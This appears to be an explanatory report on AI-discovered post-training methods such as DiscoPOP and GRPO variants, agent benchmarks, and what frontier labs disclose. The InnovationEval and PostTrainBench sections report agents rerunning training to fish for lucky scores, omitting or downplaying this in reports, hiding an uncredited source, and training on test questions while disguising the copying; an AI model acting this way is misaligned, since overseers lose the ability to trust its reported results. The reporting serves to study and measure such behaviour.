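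In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write the loss as code, so people could read each candidate directly. In Discovered Policy Optimisation, an earlier project also led by Chris Lu, people had to extract the formula from a trained network.

The first prompt contained the code and scores of several known losses. GPT-4 replied with a new loss function. A script checked that the function ran and returned output of the right shape, and sent any error message back so that GPT-4 could try again. A valid loss then replaced DPO in the last stage of an existing recipe for Google's Gemma 7B, with every other setting unchanged. GPT-4 graded the resulting model out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and the score went into the prompt for the next attempt.

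In a smaller trial on image classifiers, GPT-4 built on its earlier proposals. It first suggested a known variant of the usual loss and tuned it, then tried a squared error, and then combined the two for a further gain. The best losses also worked on other architectures and in runs of 100 passes through the data instead of five.

The preference search evaluated about 100 losses. The researchers chose one called the log ratio modulated loss and renamed it Discovered Preference Optimization, or DiscoPOP:

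$$f(\beta\rho) = \big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how abruptly that number changes. The loss is almost exactly DPO's when $\rho$ is very negative and almost purely exponential when $\rho$ is very positive. The exponential loss pushes harder than DPO's on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

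The shape in between is odd. The table shows the two losses with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both set to 0.05.

| $\rho$ | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.4 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

DPO's loss always decreases as $\rho$ increases, but DiscoPOP's has a local minimum near $\rho = -2.4$ and a local maximum near $\rho = 1.4$. Between these points, lowering the loss means lowering $\rho$, which makes the rejected answer relatively more likely. Every pair starts in this region, at $\rho = 0$, because the model starts as a copy of the reference. A person deriving a loss from a theory of preferences would be unlikely to write this one. It still trains good models, presumably because updates from other examples raise $\rho$ above 1.4 for many pairs.

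### How much DiscoPOP improved on DPO

To see whether the new losses worked beyond the test used in the search, Lu and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares one model's answers with another's. The table includes DPO, one other human-designed loss and four losses designed by GPT-4. The last column corrects for GPT-4's preference, as judge, for long answers.

| Loss | MT-Bench | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate, corrected for length |
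|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23% | 12.81% |
| DPO, Hugging Face's released model | 7.810 | 11.99% | 14.73% |
| KTO (human-designed) | 7.603 | 12.57% | 13.58% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68% | 11.41% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07% | 14.89% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63% | 15.55% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% | 14.78% |

DBAQL scored highest in the search but did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, another case of meta-overfitting, after only about 100 candidates. DiscoPOP did better on AlpacaEval, but its lead over DPO is small. Without correction for length, the win rates have standard errors of about one percentage point, so a two-point gain over DPO could partly be luck. With the correction, DiscoPOP was level with the DPO model that Hugging Face had already released.

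The differences between DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL were mostly too small to matter. The researchers picked DiscoPOP partly for its unusual properties. PADLL is much simpler. It multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9, then halves the result for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. DiscoPOP matched or beat existing methods at summarizing Reddit posts and controlling the sentiment of film reviews.

DiscoPOP counts as a new learning algorithm here because it changes only the loss. People had fixed the data, model and training code and reduced the problem to a function of a few numbers, so GPT-4 only had to write that function.

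*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a search that tunes a loss's numerical parameters on simulated robot tasks and then transfers the result to language models. The losses GPT-4 wrote were instead scored on the final task. Simulating robots takes much less compute than fine-tuning a language model, but a loss that suits robots may not suit text. The two searches change different parts of the objective, so a lab could combine their results.

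### GRPO

Preference losses train a model on a fixed set of answers. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, labs more often let the model produce its own answers and reward the correct ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a human-designed method from 2024, is a common way to do this.

GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to each question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

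$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

The advantage $A_i$ applies to every token of answer $i$. GRPO then updates the policy much as PPO does, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. It uses the group average as the expected reward, so it saves memory by not needing a second network to predict values.

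In a group of eight with three correct answers, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens in most groups when the questions are hard.

### Agents that evolved GRPO

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to search for a better algorithm than GRPO. The system, POISE, archives every algorithm it tries, along with its code, training curves, scores and a written explanation of what went right or wrong. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

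Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks earlier algorithms to build on. It considers their scores, how different they are from one another, and a statistical estimate of how good their descendants could become.
2. An agent reads the archive and relevant literature and proposes several changes. The system ranks them and keeps the most promising one.
3. The agent writes the code, and checks compare it with the proposal. The agent can fix mistakes a limited number of times.
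4. A script trains a model with the new algorithm and tests it.
5. An agent compares the result with the parent's, writes an explanation and adds everything to the archive.

The inner loop trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 5,000 mathematics problems using eight A100 GPUs. The learning rate and other basic settings stayed the same throughout. The main search evaluated GRPO and 63 variants, and fewer than half of the variants beat GRPO.

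The best algorithm POISE found descended from BN-GRPO, which scaled advantages across a whole batch and scored 44.2, below GRPO's 47.8. A simple keep-or-discard loop would have dropped BN-GRPO at that point. POISE kept it, and two generations later a descendant scored 52.5. In 11 of the 21 rounds that allow a comparison, the strongest descendant came from a parent that didn't have the highest score when POISE selected it.

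### The best variant

The winner, VM-AV-GRPO, first separates answers in a valid format from the rest. Let $V$ be the set of valid answers in a group, $R_i$ the reward, and $a$ and $b$ small constants. Then

$$\mu_V = \frac{\sum_{i\in V} R_i + a}{|V| + a + b}, \qquad \sigma_V = \sqrt{\mu_V(1-\mu_V)}$$

$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R_i-\mu_V}{\max(\sigma_V,\, \sigma_{\text{floor}})} & i \in V \\[2ex] A_{\text{floor}} & i \notin V \end{cases}$$

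The rule gives each invalid answer the fixed penalty $A_{\text{floor}}$ and ignores it when scoring the others. If invalid answers counted, a well-formatted wrong answer could score above average in a group full of them, and training would then reward it.

The constants $a$ and $b$ act like a few imaginary extra answers, some right and some wrong. The table compares the advantages for a group of eight valid answers with rewards of 0 or 1, using $a = b = 1$ as an example.

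| Correct answers | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong | VM-AV-GRPO: correct | VM-AV-GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | −0.33 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0.33 | – |

The new rule therefore still changes the model when all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right. It also penalizes valid wrong answers more when they are shorter, which discourages the model from stopping early. An answer half the average length gets twice the penalty, and one twice the average length gets half.

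POISE's explanation of its main idea is less convincing. Xia and colleagues credit AV-GRPO, the step before VM-AV-GRPO, with "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by the square root of the average squared reward minus the squared average. That is the standard deviation, so on paper the scale is the same as GRPO's, apart from the constant that prevents division by very small numbers. AV-GRPO did change the scaling of its parent, BN-GRPO, and it added a stricter format penalty and a lower bonus for randomness. Those other changes may explain why it beat GRPO. The researchers attribute the gain to a set of coordinated changes and treat explanations of individual mechanisms as hypotheses.

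### A gain of five problems

The overall score is a weighted average over six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the results for GRPO and the best variant. In the first three sets, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct; in the others, the model gets one attempt.

| Test | Weight | GRPO | VM-AV-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.20 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
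| AMC | 0.15 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Minerva | 0.15 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.15 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Overall | | 47.8 | 52.5 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a rise from 26.7% to 43.3% means solving 13 instead of 8. AIME 2025 has a weight of 0.2 in the overall score, so those five extra problems account for more than 3 of the 4.6 points gained overall. On the three larger sets, where luck matters less, the variant gained 1.2 points on one and lost slightly on the other two.

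POISE also used the overall score to guide the search. The winning score is therefore the best of 64 on tests that helped determine which algorithms were kept, so it probably overstates the real gain. A fair check would train GRPO and the winner several times each and compare them on problems the search never used.

In a second search, Xia and colleagues steered the process with plain instructions, asking for algorithms that shorten the model's answers without making them less accurate. Of ten new variants, six shortened answers, and four of those also scored higher than GRPO. The best, DACE-GRPO, cut the average length from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7 overall. It rewards short answers only when they are correct, and more strongly on easy questions. Another variant with a similar aim made answers a third longer and scored only 27.8.

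VM-AV-GRPO is also a new learning algorithm, because it changes how rewards become updates. The evidence for it is narrower than for DiscoPOP, since it was tested on a smaller model and only on mathematics. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it may not carry over to conversation, code or tool use.

### SDPO, the human yardstick in InnovationEval

GPT-4 and POISE both started with a working human method and a clear place to change it. In October 2026, Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, a test that gives an agent much less to start from. The agent has to devise a post-training technique that is new to it, and the test compares the resulting gain with the gain from a technique people had recently invented.

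The human-designed technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), published in January 2026. It addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a 200-line program fails because of one wrong function name, GRPO lowers the probability of the whole program.

SDPO uses the model as its own teacher. After an attempt $y$ at question $x$, the model sees some feedback $c$, such as an error message or a successful answer to the same question. Training code then recomputes the probability of each token of the original attempt with the feedback in view, and moves the ordinary model towards those probabilities. In its basic form the loss is

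$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, c,\, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to token $t$, and the bar means that the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during the update. With the error message in view, the model gives the wrong function name a low probability but still expects most of the other lines. The update therefore concentrates on the mistake. The model then learns to avoid it when no feedback is available.

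Like GRPO, SDPO does not need a larger model to learn from. It counts as a new learning algorithm in this report because it changes the loss but not the questions.

### What Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced

Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing baseline to beat, but no internet access. Neither was trained on the SDPO paper.

Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, while Sol's improved it slightly. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have got this gain by copying older methods.

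The agents reported better results because both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Both models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its report only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a lab using such agents would have to check every result itself, which removes much of the saving in human work. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, a fixed set of eight seeds prevented most of this score inflation.

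### Models that already knew the answer

Two newer models came out before Owen and Bye finished their report. Both were probably trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of recalling it. The test could therefore no longer measure invention, but it could still show whether a model can implement a known idea.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its report didn't mention SDPO or credit any source for the method, although the model had searched the starting code for the name. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented another change as its main invention, though that change contributed little to its score.

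In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper, but none of its attempts matched the original result. The paper's gain must therefore have depended on details of implementation and tuning that the agents failed to get right, even when they knew roughly what to build.

The test covers only one technique, SDPO, which may be an unusually demanding standard. SDPO was chosen for comparison after it had succeeded, and many human projects of this size probably also fail to produce a useful method. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other papers. They also report that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

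### Automated alignment researchers

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) reported a much better result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published two months before InnovationEval. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods reduced these failures more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did.

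This result doesn't contradict InnovationEval, because the agents had a different task. Someone had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could tell at once whether a change had helped. The method also didn't need to be a new learning algorithm. Making a model less sycophantic by training it on better examples with an ordinary loss would count as a full success. In InnovationEval, the agents had to match a finished method that had already survived its developers' own tests, so beating people's proposals would not have been enough.

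The work is good evidence that agents can improve post-training in practice, but much weaker evidence that they invent learning algorithms, because an agent can reduce a model's failures without finding a better rule for training models in general.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what agents do when they can choose any training method. An agent receives a pretrained model, a target test, ten hours on one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starting code or data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The benchmark combines four small models (up to about 4 billion parameters) with seven tests covering mathematics, science, code, tool use, writing and health advice.

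In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching models to answer in the right format. Showing the untrained models a few examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1%.

Scores have risen since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November 2026 for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the average over all seven tests and the scores on four of them.

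| Agent | Average | Tool use (BFCL) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Health advice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 20.9 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 34.9 | 28.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 32.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 27.5 | 13.6 |
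| Developer's own version | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 29.6 | 49.2 |

On this model, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained version and the developer's trained version. It beat the developer's version on tool use, and Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 beat it on health advice. These comparisons favour the agents, which trained a separate model for each test, while the developer needed one model for all tasks. The November average also covers one base model instead of four, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23.2% from March.

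The agents in the March runs got their results with existing learning algorithms. Rank and colleagues read the training scripts and found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked examples with the same next-token loss as pretraining. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, and they always used GRPO after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, yet Opus scored higher. One agent tried DPO once, and none used DiscoPOP, although it had been public for almost two years.

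The agents instead wrote many versions of the same kind of script, varying the data, formatting and settings. That was a sensible choice with ten hours and a single GPU, because good examples improve a model quickly, while a new loss might not improve it at all. Later improvements have also kept the existing rules for updating a model's parameters. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by searching for data more systematically, generating synthetic data, and giving agents a stricter workflow.

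Agents also cheated on PostTrainBench. In one group of runs, a language model judge flagged 23 cases of training on test material, 12 of them by Opus 4.6, the top scorer. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times. Opus 4.6 once copied coding problems and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the cheating that the judge caught did not raise the published averages.

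### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from how much of the problem was left to the AI. GPT-4 had to write one short function, and each attempt received a numerical score. POISE's agents could change more, but they always started from GRPO. InnovationEval required agents to carry out the whole project, and an agent could use most of its 3,000 GPU-hours on an idea that was wrong from the start.

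The studies also measured success in different ways, as the table shows.

| Work | What the machine changed | New learning algorithm? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | The preference loss | Yes | Human-designed losses |
| POISE | How GRPO turns rewards into updates | Yes | GRPO, on mathematics only |
| InnovationEval | Any part of post-training | No useful one | A recent human invention |
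| Automated alignment researchers | The post-training of small models | Not required | Ideas from 28 researchers |
| PostTrainBench | Mostly data, format and settings | No | The developers' own models |

Agents do best in this table when any improvement counts and they can measure it quickly, and worst when the improvement also has to be new. Prime Intellect saw the same pattern in its optimiser speedrun. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more generally that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify, unlike much AI research.

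The study behind that article, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their experimental design, and were slow to abandon dead ends. A second model, with different agent software, failed in the same ways.

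A search for a single formula avoids most of these problems because, as with DiscoRL, people choose the question and a script scores the answers. For now, the evidence is better for finding new post-training rules this way than for handing the whole project to a machine. That evidence still comes from small models, with DiscoPOP tested on Gemma 7B and VM-AV-GRPO on a model about a fifth of that size.

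## What frontier labs disclose about AI-invented methods in their own training

DiscoPOP and VM-AV-GRPO are public, so a frontier lab could have tried either on a much larger model, but outsiders would know only if the lab disclosed it. Labs talk about AI's part in building AI, but they may mean that AI wrote code, ran experiments, made training cheaper, or invented a learning algorithm that the lab used in a flagship run. Only the last would be direct evidence that frontier labs have adopted AI-invented algorithms.

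### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented case of machine invention inside a frontier training run comes from Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), published in May of that year, describes an agent that improves computer programs by repeating four steps:

1. A prompt sampler assembles a prompt for the language models, drawing on earlier programs.
2. Two Gemini models write new programs. The faster one, Flash, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one, Pro, supplies fewer but better-developed ones.
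3. Evaluators run each program and score it automatically.
4. A database stores the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which of them go into later prompts.

The search that found Lion worked similarly, but it made random changes to short programs, while AlphaEvolve's language models can propose changes across a whole codebase. AlphaEvolve still depends on its evaluators, so it suits problems where a script can measure progress.

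One such problem was a kernel in Gemini's training code that multiplies large matrices. Chips do this in pieces, by cutting each matrix into blocks and adding up the products of the blocks:

$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$$

Here $A_{ik}$ and $B_{kj}$ are blocks of the two matrices and $C_{ij}$ is a block of the result. Block size does not change the answer, apart from rounding, but it affects how long the chip spends moving data. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

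These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. At 1.23 times its old speed, it needs 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. No speedup of this kernel could have shortened training by more than about 5%. Google DeepMind also reports that optimizing kernels now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

The table lists other changes that Google DeepMind credits to AlphaEvolve, including some from a second post in May 2026.

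| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Low-level code for FlashAttention, a common attention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute on average |
| An arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication | Google added it to a coming TPU |
| Rules for what to keep in a cache | Found in two days instead of months |
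| Storage in Spanner, Google's database | 20% less data written for each request |

### Why a faster kernel isn't a new learning algorithm

Google trained its main model using a kernel invented by AlphaEvolve, an AI system. But like any faster kernel, this one doesn't change the learning rule, so a training step from the same weights on the same batch gives the same parameters as before, apart from rounding.

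AlphaEvolve has also rewritten an optimiser and a loss function, but the purpose was to find ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. Google DeepMind gave it the skeleton of a program that searches for these methods with gradients. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimiser, initial weights, loss function and hyperparameter sweep. The new program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method from 1969.

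AlphaEvolve came close to inventing a learning algorithm when it changed how a program uses gradients to improve a set of numbers. But those numbers described a multiplication method, and Google DeepMind doesn't report using the procedure to train a language model.

### AlphaEvolve since 2025

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure. Most of its examples concern chips, storage, science and customers' software. Its closest reference to learning algorithms is a list of research areas that includes "neural network building blocks", synthetic data and safety measures for frontier models. The building blocks are probably architectural components, and the post gives no results for them.

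Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformer models, which then trained twice as fast and improved in quality. A faster kernel alone wouldn't improve a model's quality, so something else must have changed too. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it was the data, the architecture, the settings or the learning algorithm.

Many more organisations can now run such searches. According to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), who work on the product at Google, Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026. A customer that finds a better training rule does not have to publish it.

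Neither post names a learning algorithm that AlphaEvolve invented for Gemini. The clearest documented case of a machine-discovered learning algorithm being used to train a flagship model is still Databricks' use of Lion to train DBRX.

### "No significant end-to-end acceleration"

In October 2026 Google assessed how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

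According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), part of Google's reasoning was that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports from the same assessment that AI nevertheless produced over 75% of the lab's production code. Changes with a large AI share rose from about 44% of all code changes in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

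AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it five times as fast. The project then takes 76% as long as before, a speedup of about 1.3 times. Even if coding took no time at all, the speedup would be only about 1.4 times, because the team would still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results. The 30% is only an example, and Google's finding concerns the real total.

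### Kavukcuoglu's account in November

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August 2026, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that can then help build the next ones, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

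Kavukcuoglu had given more detail in the company's podcast on November 19. According to *Deepmind*, a German summary of the interview (Schock, 2026), AI agents controlled part of the compute for developing the next Gemini, used it to run experiments, and planned and evaluated some of those experiments. But Kavukcuoglu also described each generation of Gemini as hand-built and one-off, and said the lab was still far from a full cycle without human intervention.

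Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) points out two missing figures: the share of compute that agents control, and how much of the recent models' improvement came from automated research. Without them, "a major factor" could mean anything from a modest time saving to most of the improvement.

The October and November accounts can both be true. The safety report assessed whether the whole research process had become significantly faster, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI's contribution to it. He also spoke after three more models had come out. Several releases in quick succession may reflect a lab's launch schedule as much as the pace of its research.

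Commercial motives may also have influenced the emphasis. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improvement "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and admitted that AI revenue did not justify current spending. A company planning to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure in a year benefits if investors believe that AI is already improving itself. A safety report creates the opposite incentive, because a finding of rapid acceleration could lead to demands for stricter precautions. I give the October finding more weight because it came with figures and a stated method of assessment.

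 Neither account mentions a new learning algorithm.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than Google's safety report in an essay summarised by a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (September 2026). According to the summary, he wrote that AI progress had clearly sped up since the summer and that an important reason was AI's growing role in developing its successors. He also saw the first signs of recursive self-improvement across the industry.

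OpenAI's leaders agreed that the pace had become a pressing question. In October 2025, Sam Altman had already said publicly that the company aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets don't show which methods OpenAI used to train its current models.

Staff of several leading labs also signed a joint statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces in full. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The statement starts from the premise that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This is good evidence of what people inside the labs expect, but not of who designed the optimiser or the reinforcement learning update in any existing model.

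Anthropic's most specific evidence is the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, which shows AI running useful experiments, but only on small open models.

### What the labs' tests of research ability measure

The main reason labs test whether their models can do AI research is to judge risk. They publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 included tests in which the model had to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's staff, enter machine-learning competitions and replicate published papers. It also had to diagnose problems that had delayed projects at OpenAI by at least a day.

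Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included tasks such as speeding up a kernel and a small language model's training code, and training a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic also asked some of its researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague.

Most of these tasks have a known answer or a quick numerical score. A model could do very well on them by applying published techniques, as the agents in the optimiser speedrun did. The tests also measure what a trained model can do, and a lab may never have asked it to design a training rule for its successor.

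Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes AI's role more precisely. It divides research at a frontier lab into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of it while a person supervises. Google's code changes would mostly fall around 3 or 4, since people guided 88% of them.

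If labs reported such ratings, readers could tell whether "AI does research" meant watching a training run for faults or deciding what to test next. But the ratings wouldn't show whether AI had invented anything, because an agent could get a 5 for tuning learning rates without changing AdamW's formula.

### What a detailed technical report reveals

A technical report can disclose much more than a system card. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, then on another 3.55 trillion in mid-training. The report has separate sections on the pretraining and reinforcement learning recipes, and it credits most parts of the architecture to earlier work, such as an attention pattern from Google's Gemma 3.

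Microsoft uses the phrase "hill-climbing machine" for its whole development process, including its data pipelines, training infrastructure, tests and reward design. The phrase does not refer specifically to an automated search for algorithms.

To decide on a change, Microsoft trains a scaling ladder with and without it. The published ladder has eight sizes, from 365 million active parameters to 35.6 billion. The team first fits a curve to the baseline's losses:

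$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

$C$ is the training cost, $E$ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ come from the fit. If a candidate reaches loss $L_{\text{new}}$ at cost $C_{\text{new}}$, solving the equation for the baseline's cost gives the efficiency gain:

$$\text{EG} = \frac{1}{C_{\text{new}}}\left(\frac{A}{L_{\text{new}}-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This is the speedup measured in training compute. A value of 1.1 means the baseline would need 10% more compute to match the candidate, and a value below 1 means the candidate is worse.

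A comparison between two designs can depend on whether it measures arithmetic operations or time. Microsoft compared its design, which alternates two kinds of layer, with one that used a mixture of experts in every layer and added a shared expert. The alternative scored 1.03 when measured by arithmetic operations but only 0.82 when measured by hours.

Microsoft warns that the benefits of new methods often shrink as compute grows, so it wants evidence from several model sizes. It runs most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, whereas the main training run used about 865. Even tests at many model sizes therefore leave some uncertainty about how a method will perform in the main run.

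A ladder like this would work equally well for an idea from a person or an agent. Once a change passes, it becomes part of the baseline for the next round. Unless the lab records and publishes where the idea came from, outsiders who see the finished recipe may not be able to tell that an agent proposed part of it.

### What the closed labs leave out

Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon has about one page on model training and about five on AI's effect on research. This is partly because the report is about safety, and a safety assessment doesn't need an optimiser's formula. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the optimisers of their current flagship models elsewhere either.

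Outsiders would need to know the rule, the run that used it and how the lab found it to establish that one of these models was trained with an AI-invented rule. They would also need a comparison with a well-tuned baseline to establish that the rule helped. Labs that trained large open-weight models with Muon have published the rule and the run, and Moonshot has also published comparisons.

A June 2026 statement by the optimisation researcher Rohan Anil about an unpublished optimiser shows the difficulty. Anil helped develop a large-scale version of Shampoo, a human-designed matrix optimiser, and is well placed to judge such methods. But without the formula, outsiders can't test the optimiser against Muon, check how carefully someone tuned the baseline, see whether a gain survives on larger models, or tell whether the method is new. The statement may be accurate, but it isn't documented evidence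 of a better optimiser, still less of one that AI invented.

### How much silence tells us

Absence of disclosure is not absence of use. How much a lab's silence should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely the lab would be to speak up. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at any documents, that a lab uses an AI-invented learning algorithm, and $d$ the probability that it would disclose this if it did. If the lab says nothing, the probability becomes

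$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance that a lab uses an AI-invented method. A lab that publishes its training recipes might have an 80% chance of disclosing such a method if it used one, so silence would lower the probability of use to about 8%. For a secretive lab with a 10% chance of disclosing it, silence would lower the probability only to about 28%. The absence of an AI-invented optimiser from DeepSeek's or Moonshot's reports is therefore fairly good evidence that they don't use one, while its absence from OpenAI's system cards is very weak evidence.

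Google might well want to publicise an AI-invented rule behind Gemini, since it announced a 1% saving from a kernel and, in 2023, the use of Lion in its advertising system. But it would have more reason to keep the rule secret than it had with the kernel, because competitors can copy a short formula much more easily than a kernel written for Google's own chips. It could still announce that the rule existed without publishing it, as it did with the kernel.

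Outside inspectors could confirm whether a lab had used an AI-discovered learning rule to train a flagship model, without making the rule public. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has offered to let third-party evaluators monitor its training and development over the long term, with access close to that of an employee, and OpenAI has said it would support similar reviews. The reviews are meant to check safety commitments, but inspectors could also report whether such a rule was used, if the lab allowed it.

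## What decides whether an AI-invented algorithm spreads across labs

Even if a lab announced that it had trained a flagship model with an AI-invented rule, other labs would copy it only under certain conditions. The gain would have to hold up at scale and under checking, and be large enough to justify switching. The rule would also have to work with the other labs' existing systems, and they would have to find out what it was. Human inventions face the same conditions, so Muon's history is useful evidence. Swish and squared ReLU are also useful evidence because automated searches found these activation functions and large language models now use them.

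### Survival at scale

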